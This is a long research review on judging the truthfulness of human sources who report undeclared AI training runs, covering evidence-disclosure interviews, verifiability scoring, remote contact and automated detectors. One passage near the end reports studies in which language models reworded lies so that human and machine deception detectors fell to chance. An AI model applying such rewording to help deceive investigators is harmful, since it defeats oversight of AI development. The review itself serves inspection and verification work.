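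Meta-analyses support the finding that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do. Vrij and colleagues cite one that pooled eight studies and found a gap of 1.06 standard deviations. The formula used for the concealed information test converts that to an accuracy index (A) of 0.77, which is useful but lower than the polygraph's typical laboratory results. A larger update, Oleszkiewicz and Watson's *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), found that both late and gradual disclosure produced more inconsistencies from guilty suspects than early disclosure did. It also found signs that small studies reported larger effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The true effects may therefore be smaller.

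Researchers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as an inconsistency. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) examines a different verbal sign of lying, but its criticism applies here: researchers who code statements by hand can make many choices that produce false positives. For example, Li and colleagues counted an answer such as "I can't remember exactly" as a statement-evidence inconsistency. They knew who was lying in their experiment, but an inspector who used the same rule would penalise an honest engineer for admitting a gap in memory.

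Hartwig or Granhag, or both, took part in all three training studies. This does not make the results wrong, but an inspectorate should want to see the method work for people who did not invent it. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), two psychologists in Oslo, are more detached. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, they reject most verbal methods as unready for practical use, but they consider a free account followed by late, gradual disclosure of evidence the best general advice currently available. They argue partly from common sense that when a statement contradicts established facts, the interviewer learns something without having to infer what the person is thinking.

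### Questioning a source about power records

The experiments tested suspects who denied wrongdoing. The engineer is accusing somebody else, so the method would have to change. Suppose the inspectorate has privately obtained hourly electricity records showing that the data centre usually draws 12 megawatts. On 3 March the load rises to 42 megawatts and stays there for six weeks, except for nine hours on 21 March when it falls back to 12. An extra 30 megawatts is roughly what 20,000 busy AI chips and their cooling might use, but the records do not show what the chips were computing.

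The engineer agrees to an interview and does not know about the records. The inspectors first list honest reasons why a real insider might not mention the interruption. The engineer may have had the day off, worked in a different hall or had no access to the monitoring system. They then ask the following questions in order:

1. Please tell us everything you know about this work, starting from when you first heard about it.
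2. Which weeks were you at the site, and which halls did you work in?
3. How did you know that the chips were training a model?
4. When did the run start and finish, and how did you find out?
5. Would you have heard about a delivery of equipment, a visit by senior managers or an interruption to the run? Did any of these happen?

If the answers leave something to explain, the inspectors disclose what they know in stages:

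6. We have information that something changed at the site in March. What might that be?
7. We have information that much of the equipment stopped for several hours in the second half of March. Do you know anything about that?
8. Electricity records show that the load fell by 30 megawatts for nine hours on 21 March. Can you help us understand this?

The fifth question hides the interruption among other events so that it does not stand out. Four kinds of source might answer as follows:

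| Source | Before disclosure | During disclosure | Comparison with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest insider | "A cooling fault stopped the run about three weeks in. It restarted the next morning." | Repeats this and corrects the date | Agrees, apart from small errors |
| Honestly mistaken insider | Describes the same fault, and says it must have been training because the chips never had a quiet hour | Repeats this | Agrees |
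| Fabricator | "It ran for six weeks without stopping." | "Now that you mention it, there was a short pause." | Contradicts the records, then their own account |
| Well-briefed planted source | Describes the fault and gives roughly the right date | Adds accurate detail | Agrees |

Only the fabricator has trouble, because the fabricator does not know about the interruption and guesses wrong. The interview therefore tests knowledge. SUE theory gives a different reason for trouble, which fits the thief in Hartwig's experiment, who knew about the briefcase and hid that knowledge. A more careful fabricator might say that long runs always have a few interruptions, which is vague enough to fit almost any record.

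The mistaken engineer's answer to the third question reveals that they only inferred the training run from how busy the chips were. Inspectors could ask that question without any power records. The planted source is the hardest to catch. If the chips were really answering customers' requests, the source can describe the power use truthfully and lie only about what the chips were doing, and inspectors cannot use the power records to disprove that lie.

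Suppose 200 sources make such allegations: 100 honest insiders whose reports are true, 40 who are honestly mistaken, 40 fabricators and 20 planted sources. Suppose also that 85 per cent of the fabricators contradict the records and 15 per cent of everyone else appears to, roughly the rates at which Hartwig's trained interviewers judged liars and truth-tellers deceptive. Then 58 sources appear to contradict the records, of whom 34 are fabricators and 15 are honest insiders. Of the 142 whose accounts fit the records, 85 have true reports. Fitting the records raises the chance that an allegation is true only from 50 to 60 per cent, because the accounts of mistaken and planted sources are as likely to fit as those of honest insiders.

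### Evidence that is missing, wrong or expected

Inspectors cannot use SUE without independent evidence about the matter in dispute. The electricity records can help show when the chips were busy and roughly how many there were, but not whether a minister approved the run or whether the operator had a licence. For many anonymous reports, the inspectorate would have no private evidence about the site. It could then ask the source for details it can check, which is a different method from SUE.

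The evidence also has to be correct, and in the main SUE experiments it always was. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* (van Beek, Bull and Chen, 2021) tested what happens when it is not. Fifty Dutch police interviewers, with an average of 15 years' experience, questioned students about a staged phone theft. One witness had claimed that the student had tried to find a buyer for the phone, and the interviewers did not know that this was false. Every student denied the claim, explained that they had once quarrelled with the witness and gave an alibi that the police could check.

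Only 11 interviewers visibly took up this new information. Thirty-five responded neutrally and four dismissed it. Some of the neutral interviewers may have been more open-minded than they appeared, since they were following a prepared plan and several wrote afterwards that the student might be innocent. But one wrote that the student's denial, which was true, was clearly a sign of lying. More experienced interviewers were less likely to take up the correction, although this may be because they trained under older methods.

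An inspectorate could easily make the same mistake with power records. Suppose the data centre runs its extra chips on gas generators, so the grid records show no increase in March. An honest engineer who describes 20,000 chips running would then contradict the inspectors' evidence and look like a fabricator. If the records come from the accused operator, one forged set could discredit every honest witness. Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones argue that interviewers should disclose evidence in a way that also tests its reliability, and that training in this makes them more willing to seek clarification. Here, the inspectors should ask how the site gets its power before concluding that the engineer is lying.

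A source may also expect the evidence. A burglar may not know that a camera filmed him, but any state knows that data centres use a lot of electricity and that somebody meters it. A competent intelligence service would check its agent's story against the site's real power use before sending the agent. Evidence the service did not know about would work much better, but inspectors can seldom be sure they have any.

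### Contradictions without deceit

An honest source may contradict correct evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants learned their story one day before the interview and first had to retell it on video to prove that they understood it. The engineer might be recalling events from several months earlier, and may put the cooling fault in April or confuse it with a fault during another run. An inspector should give little weight to an error about one date, but more if somebody who says they were watching the monitors all night claims that the run never stopped.

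Limited access also causes contradictions. An engineer who maintained only one hall may report that nothing happened on 21 March because that hall kept running. The questions about dates, halls and access should bring this out, but the inspectors need to ask them before disclosing the records, because a fabricator who knows what the records show could give the same explanation.

Truthful insiders also have reasons to avoid questions. If the engineer says which weeks they worked, the employer might identify them from a leaked transcript. They may also want to protect a colleague or hide their own part in concealing the run. SUE theory treats avoidance as a liar's strategy, so an interviewer who applies it mechanically will suspect the most cautious witnesses. Li and colleagues' participants were not allowed to refuse to answer or remain silent, because no interview technique works on somebody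 who says nothing. They also risked losing only a small payment, whereas the engineer might risk prison.

Repeating the interview does not solve the problem by itself. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* that inconsistencies between interviews are not a reliable sign of lying, because liars deliberately repeat the same story. They report that consistency and evasive answers do separate liars from truth-tellers when the interviewer makes repetition difficult. A planted source with a memorised account might therefore have more trouble with a second interview that asks about the run from a new angle, such as who was on duty each night. But the state could use the time between interviews to supply better answers.

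### What a planted source can learn from the questions

A planted source can report every question to the state that sent them, whereas a burglar who learns what the police know can seldom do much with it after the interview. If the inspectors reveal the electricity records, the state may learn how they monitor its data centres, and it could find and punish whoever supplied the data. It could also hide the next run by using generators or keeping the site's power use constant.

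Questions can reveal what inspectors know even when the inspectors disclose nothing. A source who is asked whether a run stopped in March may guess that the inspectors have noticed an interruption. A state could exploit this by sending several sources with slightly different stories. If inspectors question only the source who says the run never stopped, the state learns which detail they can check.

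Inspectors can reduce the risk by asking every source the same broad set of questions and by choosing evidence that would do little damage if exposed. They can also stop after the fifth question. By then, a fabricator who says the run never stopped has already contradicted the records, so the inspectors lose only the changes of story that disclosure might provoke. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues accept that revealing all the evidence may not be in an investigation's interest.

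However, stopping early would deprive honest sources of the chance to explain. An engineer who misdated the cooling fault could correct the mistake after hearing about 21 March, and one who knew about the gas generators could tell the inspectors that their records were incomplete. If the inspectors keep quiet to protect their methods, they should treat an unexplained contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that the source lied.

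## Verifiability questioning

An inspectorate with no private evidence about a site can still ask a source for details that it could check later. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced the verifiability approach (VA) in 2014. It treats checkable details as a sign of honesty and judges an account by how many it contains, even if nobody ever checks them.

### The liar's dilemma

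A detail is verifiable if another person or a record could confirm it. *Verbal Lie Detection* counts activities that the speaker carried out with a named person, or that a named person witnessed. It also counts anything that a camera recorded or that left a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt. If the engineer says they had lunch with Anna Berg and paid by card, inspectors could ask Anna Berg or look for the payment. They would have no witness to ask and no record to look for if the engineer said they ate alone on a bench.

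Liars want to give plenty of detail because they know that a detailed account sounds honest, but they also know that a false detail can expose them if somebody checks it. One way to avoid this risk is to give vivid details that nobody can check. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, give the example of a man who says he lit a cigarette in a park, dropped it on the wet grass when a rabbit startled him, and swore because it was his last. According to *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, such details make a false account look more like a true one, which is why the verifiability approach considers the kind of detail as well as the amount.

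The dilemma depends on the liar having something to fear from a check. A suspect whose alibi is disproved may go to prison, but a fabricator who writes to an inspectorate anonymously loses very little if a detail turns out to be false, and so may be more willing to risk giving details that can be checked.

### Coding two accounts of the same run

To score a statement, a coder marks every detail about what the person did or perceived, and about where and when it happened, then decides which of these details are verifiable. General facts, habits and reasons do not count, because they add nothing about the event. The score is either the number of verifiable details or a ratio, usually verifiable details divided by all details. The ratio is meant to allow for some people talking more than others.

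Suppose two people report the same training run.

Account A: "On 4 March I used my badge to enter Hall 2. Maria Lind was changing a pump by the north door. At 9.40 I phoned the supplier's help desk. That evening I saw the training job on a screen. The company wanted to beat a rival."

Account B: "Early one morning in March I walked into the main hall. The fans were deafening and the air smelled of hot plastic. A man hurried past me towards the back. I saw the training job on a screen, and a colleague saw it too."

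| Account | Details, separated by semicolons | Number | How inspectors could check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On 4 March; I badged in; Hall 2 | 3 | Badge log |
| A | Maria Lind was changing a pump; by the north door | 2 | Maria Lind |
| A | At 9.40; I phoned the help desk | 2 | Phone record |
| A | That evening; I saw the training job on a screen | 2 | No known way |
| A | The company wanted to beat a rival | 0 | Not coded, because it is a reason |
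| B | Early one morning in March; I walked in; the main hall | 3 | No known way |
| B | Deafening fans; smell of hot plastic | 2 | No known way |
| B | A man hurried past; towards the back | 2 | No known way |
| B | I saw the training job on a screen; a colleague saw it too | 2 | The colleague, if inspectors can find out who it was |

Each account contains nine details. In account A, seven are verifiable, a ratio of 0.78. Account B has no verifiable details if the coder requires a named witness, and two (0.22) if the coder accepts an unnamed colleague.

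Researchers disagree about which details count as verifiable. Nahari explains in *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* (2023) that some coders accept an unnamed friend as a witness because an investigator could ask for the name, while others reject the friend because the speaker chose not to give it. Coders also differ over what counts as one detail. "There was a map on the table" contains three details for those who count words and two for those who count pieces of information. Coders who have trained together on one scheme usually agree well, but scores from different studies may not be comparable.

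In *Noise in the Verifiability Approach to Lie Detection*, Gálvez-García, Mena-Chamorro and colleagues (2025) had untrained people count the details in alibis. The counts varied a great deal, and this disagreement was a major source of error. A fixed rule for classifying statements from the counts was right 61 per cent of the time but had a false alarm rate of 59 per cent. Having judges reach a consensus lowered the false alarm rate to 30 per cent.

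### Telling people that their details may be checked

Most lie tests work less well on people who understand them. The VA's developers think that theirs works better when people know how it works, and they recommend explaining it before the person gives an account. This explanation is called the information protocol. An inspector might say, "Please include, where you can, details that we could check, such as names, times, messages or records. We may check them." An honest engineer can search their memory for more of these details, while a fabricator would have to invent them and risk the inspectors checking.

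The largest recent test appears to support this. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, asked 410 people in Italy to write to their doctor about a COVID-19 infection. Half had had the disease and half made it up. Honest writers gave an average of 4.66 verifiable details without the information protocol and 10.96 with it, while fakers gave 2.37 without it and 2.32 with it.

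The gap in the informed groups is about four standard deviations, roughly eight times the average in earlier research. It would be unwise to expect a similar gap elsewhere. People who have been ill have test results and pharmacy visits to write about, and nobody checked whether the statements were true. The study also offered no reward for being convincing, so the fakers had little reason to try hard. In earlier experiments on faked symptoms, cited by Ribatti and colleagues, fakers who received the protocol invented verifiable details and wrote longer statements than honest people did.

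### What the meta-analyses and the replication found

*The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso, Vrij and Nahari, 2021), one of two meta-analyses published that year, combined 20 studies with 1,532 participants. Truth-tellers gave more verifiable details than liars, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. The gap in the ratio, based on 18 studies, was 0.49 standard deviations. The difference in the number of verifiable details was larger with the information protocol, and also depended on whether the statement described an event. The difference in the ratio depended on the medium in which people gave their statements.

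*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found a gap of 0.49 between truthful and deceptive statements in the number of verifiable details, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.74. The gap was substantially larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. Both findings suggest the approach would work less well for an inspectorate, because the engineer is making an accusation rather than giving an alibi, and almost any source, honest or not, badly wants the inspectors to believe them.

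The two meta-analyses drew on the same small body of research, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A review that Verschuere and colleagues cite found 13 published reports on the VA, all with at least one of the method's three originators as an author. The reports' results ranged from no difference to a difference of more than one standard deviation. Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the studies were too small, that the originators worked on many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had tested the method in real cases. In *Using a model statement to enhance the verifiability approach*, people gave one true and one false account of a bad experience, and the two did not differ in the number of verifiable details.

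Verschuere and colleagues therefore repeated one of the most successful experiments, in which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher had found a gap of 1.14 among people who received the information protocol. They published their plan, including the coding rules, before collecting any data. In Amsterdam, 34 participants stole an exam from a university mailbox and copied it, while 38 others spent 15 minutes on ordinary campus activities. The experimenters then told all the participants that an exam was missing, that they were suspects, and that the interviewer would see whether their details could be verified. Each person wrote an account of the past 15 minutes. Two coders scored the accounts without knowing who was guilty.

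| Average per statement | Truth-tellers | Liars | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable details | 7.18 | 3.76 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable details | 17.63 | 13.79 | 0.38 |
| All details | 24.82 | 17.56 | 0.80 |

Honest participants gave more verifiable details than liars, as predicted, but the gap was less than half that in the original study, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.98. Without one honest participant who supplied 43 verifiable details, the range includes zero. The ratio of verifiable to unverifiable details did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had also expected liars to give more unverifiable details, but found no sign that they did.

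The replication did not copy the original study exactly. Truth-tellers in the original had 30 minutes of activity to describe, which may have given them more details to name. The replication was more independent than earlier work, although Verschuere discloses a long-standing collaboration with two of the originators.

A count of all details separated liars from truth-tellers better than a count of verifiable details, and Verschuere and colleagues found that this was also true of the original data (1.56 against 1.14). If this holds generally, deciding which details are verifiable adds nothing. Nahari objects that a larger gap between the groups in an experiment does not make a better tool. In one study, participants who knew that detail makes an account credible added more of it, and the total no longer distinguished liars from truth-tellers. This objection is serious for an inspectorate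 that worries about coached sources, but the experiments on faked symptoms suggest that liars can also pad an account with false verifiable details.

Only 46 per cent of the Amsterdam participants thought anyone was likely to check their details. Liars might have been more cautious if they had expected a check. Among those who did expect one, the gap was 0.64, but this group had only 33 people, and the difference could easily be chance.

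### What a gap of half a standard deviation means for one stranger

A gap of 0.49 can sound respectable until an inspector has to use it on one person. If the scores of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves of equal width, the formula used for the concealed information test gives an accuracy index (A) of:

A = Φ(0.49 / √2) ≈ 0.64

Guessing would give 0.5. With a single person to judge, the inspector also needs a cut-off. The best one for an even mix lies halfway between the two averages, half of 0.49 from each:

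share judged correctly = Φ(0.49 / 2) ≈ 0.60

Verifiability questioning is 60 per cent accurate, compared with 54 per cent for unaided judgement and 50 per cent for guessing. A liar is about 1.5 times as likely as a truth-teller to score below the cut-off. If one source in ten is lying, a score below the cut-off raises the probability that a source is lying from 10 to 14 per cent, and a score above it lowers the probability to 7 per cent.

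Even this assumes that the inspector knows the cut-off. In the original experiment, the halfway point was about 12.5 verifiable details. The average honest participant in Amsterdam gave 7.18, so an inspector using the earlier cut-off would have called that person a liar. Brennen and Magnussen compare the problem to judging whether a piece of string is long without seeing any other string. An engineer's account of six weeks in a data centre differs from both experiments more than they differ from each other.

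An A of 0.64 is far below the polygraph's laboratory median of about 0.85, but the two figures are not fairly comparable. The polygraph results come from scores that combine several bodily measures over repeated questions, in studies that met the National Research Council's minimum standards. The verifiability result is for one sign, averaged over many kinds of statement, with and without the information protocol. It is also converted from a difference between averages by assuming bell curves, which is convenient but inaccurate. In Amsterdam, for example, the standard deviation of the honest group's count (8.35) was larger than its average. The polygraph may well be more accurate, but we can't tell by how much from these figures. A proper comparison would use both methods on the same people.

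### Complications and harder questions

Other verbal methods have similar problems. Experts developed Criteria-Based Content Analysis for children's testimony, and courts in many countries admit it. It scores a statement on features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Brennen and Magnussen report that even on an optimistic estimate of its accuracy, a cut-off that caught 95 per cent of lies would also reject 75 per cent of true statements. A cut-off that rejected only 1 per cent of true statements would catch fewer than 9 per cent of lies.

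Vrij and others have proposed treating complications as a separate cue, defined more broadly to include anything that makes a story less simple. For example, an engineer might say that their badge failed, so they had to come in through the loading bay. In theory, liars leave such things out because they take imagination to invent and make the story harder to keep straight. Complications are easier to count during an interview than details, because one complication may contain half a dozen details.

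Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, found that truth-tellers reported more complications than liars, by 0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations. Liars gave more stereotyped information, which for a data centre might be that it is full of noisy servers, and more excuses for not knowing something. It would be risky for an inspectorate to count such excuses against a source. An honest engineer might say "I can't describe the software because I only worked on the cooling", and inspectors need to know that.

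Vrij and Palena's team was summarising its own experiments, which used trips, memorable events and mock spy missions. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* reviewed 30 publications on complications and found consistent definitions and results that might well be repeatable. However, the coding instructions and raw data were not public, so outsiders could not check how researchers reached their counts.

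Interviewers can also try to make lying harder. They may ask for the story in reverse order, encourage the person to say more, or ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as where everybody sat at a meeting. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) reported 71 per cent accuracy for these techniques and 56 per cent for standard interviews. Fourteen of the studies it reviewed compared the two directly.

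Critics reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. According to Brennen and Magnussen, the critics objected that the meta-analysis had mixed different outcome measures and relied on control groups that did unusually badly, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit*, repeated and extended two earlier experiments on the reverse-order technique under a plan registered in advance. They found no support for the idea that it improves lie detection, and advised against training practitioners in it before its theory is better developed.

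The theory that extra mental effort exposes liars was already in doubt. Neequaye (2022), in *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examined how 24 publications justified it. The publications drew on a shared set of arguments, but so unsystematically that it was unclear which argument a researcher would have to test to disprove the theory.

A question the engineer hasn't prepared for can still be worth asking. If the engineer says who sat where at the shift meeting, inspectors may be able to compare the answer with someone else's. That comparison is useful even without a theory about how hard it is to lie.

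### Counting checkable details and checking them

A high count of verifiable details is weak evidence that the speaker is sincere. If inspectors check a detail and find that it is true, they have corroboration, which auditors and journalists used long before psychologists studied lying. Corroboration does not depend on liars behaving differently from honest people. For example, a phone record confirms a call even if the speaker is nervous, talkative or trying to manipulate the count.

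Corroboration can also be much stronger evidence than a high verifiability score, which is only about 1.5 times as likely from a truth-teller as from a liar. Suppose 90 per cent of people who were on the shift, but only 5 per cent of outsiders, could correctly name the person who was changing the pump. A correct name would then be 18 times as likely from someone who was there as from an outsider.

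But inspectors have to look at which details they have confirmed. The seven verifiable details in account A depend on just three sources, the badge log, Maria Lind and the phone record. Finding the badge entry confirms three details at once, but it is still only one piece of evidence. All seven details are about the writer's working day. Nobody else can confirm the sighting of the training job, which is the only detail that bears on the allegation. Account A could therefore get a high score and pass every check, and the inspectors would still have good evidence only that the writer was at work on 4 March.

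Employees who are planted or honestly mistaken could pass these checks, as they could a comparison with the power records. Vrij and colleagues (2026) note that when people lie by omission, everything they report may be true. A planted employee might leave out only who asked them to write.

A failed check does not prove that the source lied, because an honest engineer may have the wrong day and an accused operator may have deleted the badge record. Inspectors need to distinguish details they could not confirm from details they disproved. Some checks may have to be ruled out altogether because they would reveal the source's identity to the operator.

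Checking takes time and money, which affects what liars do. *Lie Detection: A Strategic Analysis of the Verifiability Approach* uses game theory to study an investigator who must spend resources to verify a statement, and who can verify it more reliably if the speaker gives more details. A liar then has a reason to stay vague, because details make a lie easier to catch and a speaker caught in a falsehood may face an extra penalty. But if an inspectorate received thousands of reports and was known to check very few, a fabricator could name imaginary colleagues with little risk. The warning in the information protocol would then do little to deter fabricators.

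The protocol may be more useful for getting leads than for catching liars. Honest writers in the Italian experiment gave more than twice as many verifiable details when they had received it. Even if a fabricator could match that number, inspectors would have more details to check, and checking would expose invented names and records. Inspectors could also use the number of verifiable details to decide which reports to investigate first, as long as they did not treat the others as false, because Account B, for example, may come from an honest engineer who is afraid to name a colleague.

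### A true insider with one false claim

The accounts discussed so far were either entirely true or entirely false, as in most experiments. Real liars often mix truth and falsehood. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) cites two studies in which 67 and 86 per cent of liars built their stories partly from their own experiences.

In one study, 1,042 people wrote a true account of a personal event, such as a job interview or a car accident, and a version with lies that would benefit them, then marked the false parts. About two-thirds of a typical deceptive account was true, and most of the false details came from the writer's own past. The instructions ruled out inventing a new event, so that share partly reflects the study's design and is weak evidence of how much truth liars choose to include. The true and deceptive versions differed only slightly in their language,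 and a language model trained on these statements classified just 64 per cent correctly.

Suppose the engineer really worked on the undeclared run and gives an account with 20 details, of which 14 are verifiable, a ratio of 0.70. The engineer then adds the invention about the minister: "On 2 February I saw the energy minister sign the approval." This adds two details, and both count as verifiable because they involve an identifiable person and a document. The ratio rises to 16 out of 22, or 0.73, so the false claim makes the account look slightly more honest.

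A vaguer version with two unverifiable details would lower the ratio only to 0.64, which no inspector would notice. A score for a whole statement cannot show which sentence is false. Loconte and Kleinberg report that researchers did not improve detection by comparing the suspicious part with the rest, even though the true parts show how the person writes when telling the truth.

Inspectors would do better to judge each claim separately and ask how the engineer knows it. The badge log supports only the claim that the engineer was at the site. Neither the log nor the electricity records have any bearing on the claim about the minister, however accurate the engineer has been about everything else.

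Suppose the inspectors then learn that the minister was abroad on 2 February. The badge log and electricity records are as reliable as before, but anything that depends on the engineer's word alone, such as what was on the screen, is now less certain. How much less depends on how often people with true reports embellish them. Imagine that the inspectors had put the chance that the engineer invented the run at 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of sources with a real violation to report add a false claim of this sort, and 30 per cent of those who invented the violation do, the discovery triples the odds of invention from 1:4 to 3:4. That raises the chance that the engineer invented the run to 43 per cent, so the run is still more likely to be real than not.

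## Interviewing a source who is remote or anonymous

The engineer who reported the training run did so anonymously through a website, so the inspectors cannot interview the engineer in person. Distance and anonymity often occur together, but they rule out different methods.

### Four conditions of contact

Interviewing a source remotely mainly rules out instruments such as the polygraph, which requires sensors on the body and an examiner who controls the room. An examiner could in principle test an anonymous source in person, even a masked one, because the test does not require a name. But anonymity deprives inspectors mainly of context. If they do not know whether a source repairs pumps or schedules training runs, they cannot judge which details the source ought to know.

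Inspectors may interview a named source in person or, if the source is in another country, by video call. An anonymous source may have a secure mailbox where inspectors can reply, or may send one message and never make contact again.

| Method | Named and present | Named and remote | Anonymous, able to reply | Anonymous, single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison question polygraph | Possible | Only if an examiner can reach the source | No | No |
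| Concealed information test | Possible, if inspectors know a detail the source is hiding | Same, and only with an examiner on site; a forced choice test works without sensors | Forced choice test only, and the source can get help | No |
| Strategic use of evidence | Possible, if inspectors have private evidence | Possible on a live call | Weaker, because the source has time to prepare and an unknown role | Inspectors can compare the message with their records but cannot ask questions |
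| Verifiability approach | Possible | Possible | Possible, but inspectors don't know what details to expect | Possible, if the website gives the instructions first |

The verifiability approach is the method best suited to a source who sends only one message, because the website can print the information protocol above the box where the source writes. Evidence that the inspectorate keeps private is less useful, because nobody can ask the source about it. For example, a fabricator who never mentions whether the run stopped has not contradicted the electricity records.

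A mailbox lets inspectors ask follow-up questions, but they may still not know the source's role. In the interview about the power records, the inspectors asked the engineer which weeks he or she had worked and in which halls. An anonymous engineer has good reason to refuse both questions, because the answers could reveal who he or she is. Without those answers, the inspectors cannot tell whether a mistake means that the source is fabricating or that the source worked in another hall.

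On a video call, a named source has to answer spontaneously, but the interviewer sees only part of the room. Someone off camera could be holding up notes for a planted source. A security officer could also be off camera watching an honest source, who might then withdraw a true report.

### Phone calls and written accounts

Inspectors lose little by not seeing the source. According to Brennen and Magnussen, researchers agree that more than 50 years of work have produced no reliable nonverbal sign of lying. Bond and DePaulo found that people tell lies from truth more accurately when they can hear the speaker than when they can only watch.

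The verifiability approach has also been tested on written accounts, including those of students in the Amsterdam replication and people in Italy who described a COVID-19 infection. However, in the meta-analysis by Palena and colleagues, the gap in the ratio of verifiable details depended on the medium. Writers, unlike speakers, can also delete a careless detail before anyone sees it. Inspectors should therefore not apply a cut-off from spoken interviews to a written message.

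Police in England and Wales regularly talk to informants by phone. Calls are quicker to arrange than meetings and let informants report while their memories are fresh. *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* (Nunan, Stanier and colleagues, 2020) analysed 105 recorded calls between seven police officers, known as source handlers, and their informants. The average call lasted seven minutes and produced 87 items of information, with "she was driving a car" counted as three items.

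Informants gave more information when handlers showed more attention, for example by encouraging them, paraphrasing what they had said or asking follow-up questions (correlation 0.83). Friendliness was not significantly related to the amount of information. But the researchers counted each behaviour over the whole call, and a longer call has room for more encouragement and more information, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of attention.

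Nunan, Stanier and colleagues, in *Source Handler telephone interactions with covert human intelligence sources*, counted 2,085 questions in the same calls. Fewer than 4 per cent were open-ended, such as "Tell me more about the part where...". The count included encouragements such as "uh huh", which made up nearly half of the total. Without them, the open-ended share would be about 7 per cent. Open-ended questions drew more than six items of information each on average, compared with about four for narrower ones. Handlers may have avoided open-ended questions to save time, since a long call can expose an informant.

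The researchers could not check whether the informants' reports were true, so these studies show how much sources say but not how honest they are. They do suggest that seven minutes may be too short for strategic use of evidence, which begins with a long free account and also needs questions that rule out innocent explanations. The informants also already knew their handlers, whereas the engineer would be talking to a stranger.

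Inspectors could begin with an open question. Nunan and colleagues cite a laboratory simulation of calls to the police in which callers who were asked to "tell me everything" gave more correct details, and their accounts were no less accurate.

### What a delay allows

On a live call, a fabricator has to answer at once when asked whether anything interrupted the training run. If the interviewer sends the question to a mailbox instead, the fabricator can spend two days looking for news about the site or asking a former employee. A planted source can forward the question to the intelligence service that sent them, which may have the site's real records. Honest sources also benefit from the delay, because they can check a calendar and correct a date.

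A delay should therefore reduce contradictions from both liars and truth-tellers, and how strongly a contradiction suggests lying will depend on which group improves more. Suppose that, with time to prepare, 30 per cent of liars and 10 per cent of truth-tellers contradict the evidence. If one source in ten is lying, a source who contradicts the evidence has a 25 per cent chance of lying, compared with 39 per cent for a source whom Hartwig's trained interviewers disbelieved. An account without contradictions lowers the chance only from 10 to 8 per cent.

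Inspectors could arrange a live text chat to get quicker answers, but they would not know who else was in the room with the source. A source who has to be online at a fixed time is also easier for a state to find.

Sources can also have a language model write or edit their answers. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) found that the accuracy of both human and machine lie detection fell to chance when a language model had reworded the lies to fool that kind of judge. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) later found that a language model was better than people at rewording lies so that a text classifier accepted them as true.

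Inspectors should not reject a message because it sounds as if an AI wrote it. An honest engineer may use a language model to translate a report, or to hide a writing style that colleagues would recognise. Inspectors should give little weight to the wording of any written account and concentrate on facts they can check. They should also ask the source to confirm each important fact separately, in case the language model added a detail that the source missed.

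### Automated judgements of truthfulness

An inspectorate that receives thousands of messages might want software to sort the true from the false. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on such software and pooled the results of 3,653 models. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average accuracy was 74.4 per cent. Newer techniques had hardly improved it. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did about one percentage point worse than older statistical models.

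If software with this accuracy misjudges liars and truth-tellers at the same rate, it is about 2.9 times as likely to flag a liar as a truth-teller. Among 1,000 reports, 100 of them deceptive, it would flag 74 deceptive reports and 230 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged reports would be honest.

Accuracy would probably be lower on reports about data centres. When researchers tested models on a different dataset from the one used for training, predicted accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points, and some models have dropped to chance on a new subject. Only 24 per cent of models had been tested this way. Fake reviews were the subject of 42 per cent of the research reports. In the most widely reused dataset, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones, so software could do well by recognising where a review came from. An inspectorate would have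 no collection of true and false reports about AI data centres to train a model on, so every message would be on a subject new to the model.

Loconte and colleagues still consider software the best available way to judge written statements, because it is consistent and can handle many of them. They also suggest using it to count features of a statement instead of giving a verdict. That use seems more suitable for an inspectorate. Software that marks every date, place and document in a message would save inspectors time, and they could easily see and correct its mistakes.

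General-purpose language models have done much worse as judges. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four of them judge 700 statements, including court testimony, hotel reviews and interviews with people who denied cheating. In half of the runs, the model could consult publications on one of seven theories of deception. The models were right 54.5 per cent of the time with a theory and 54.6 per cent without one, about the same as people using ordinary judgement. One of the four was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so stronger models might do better.

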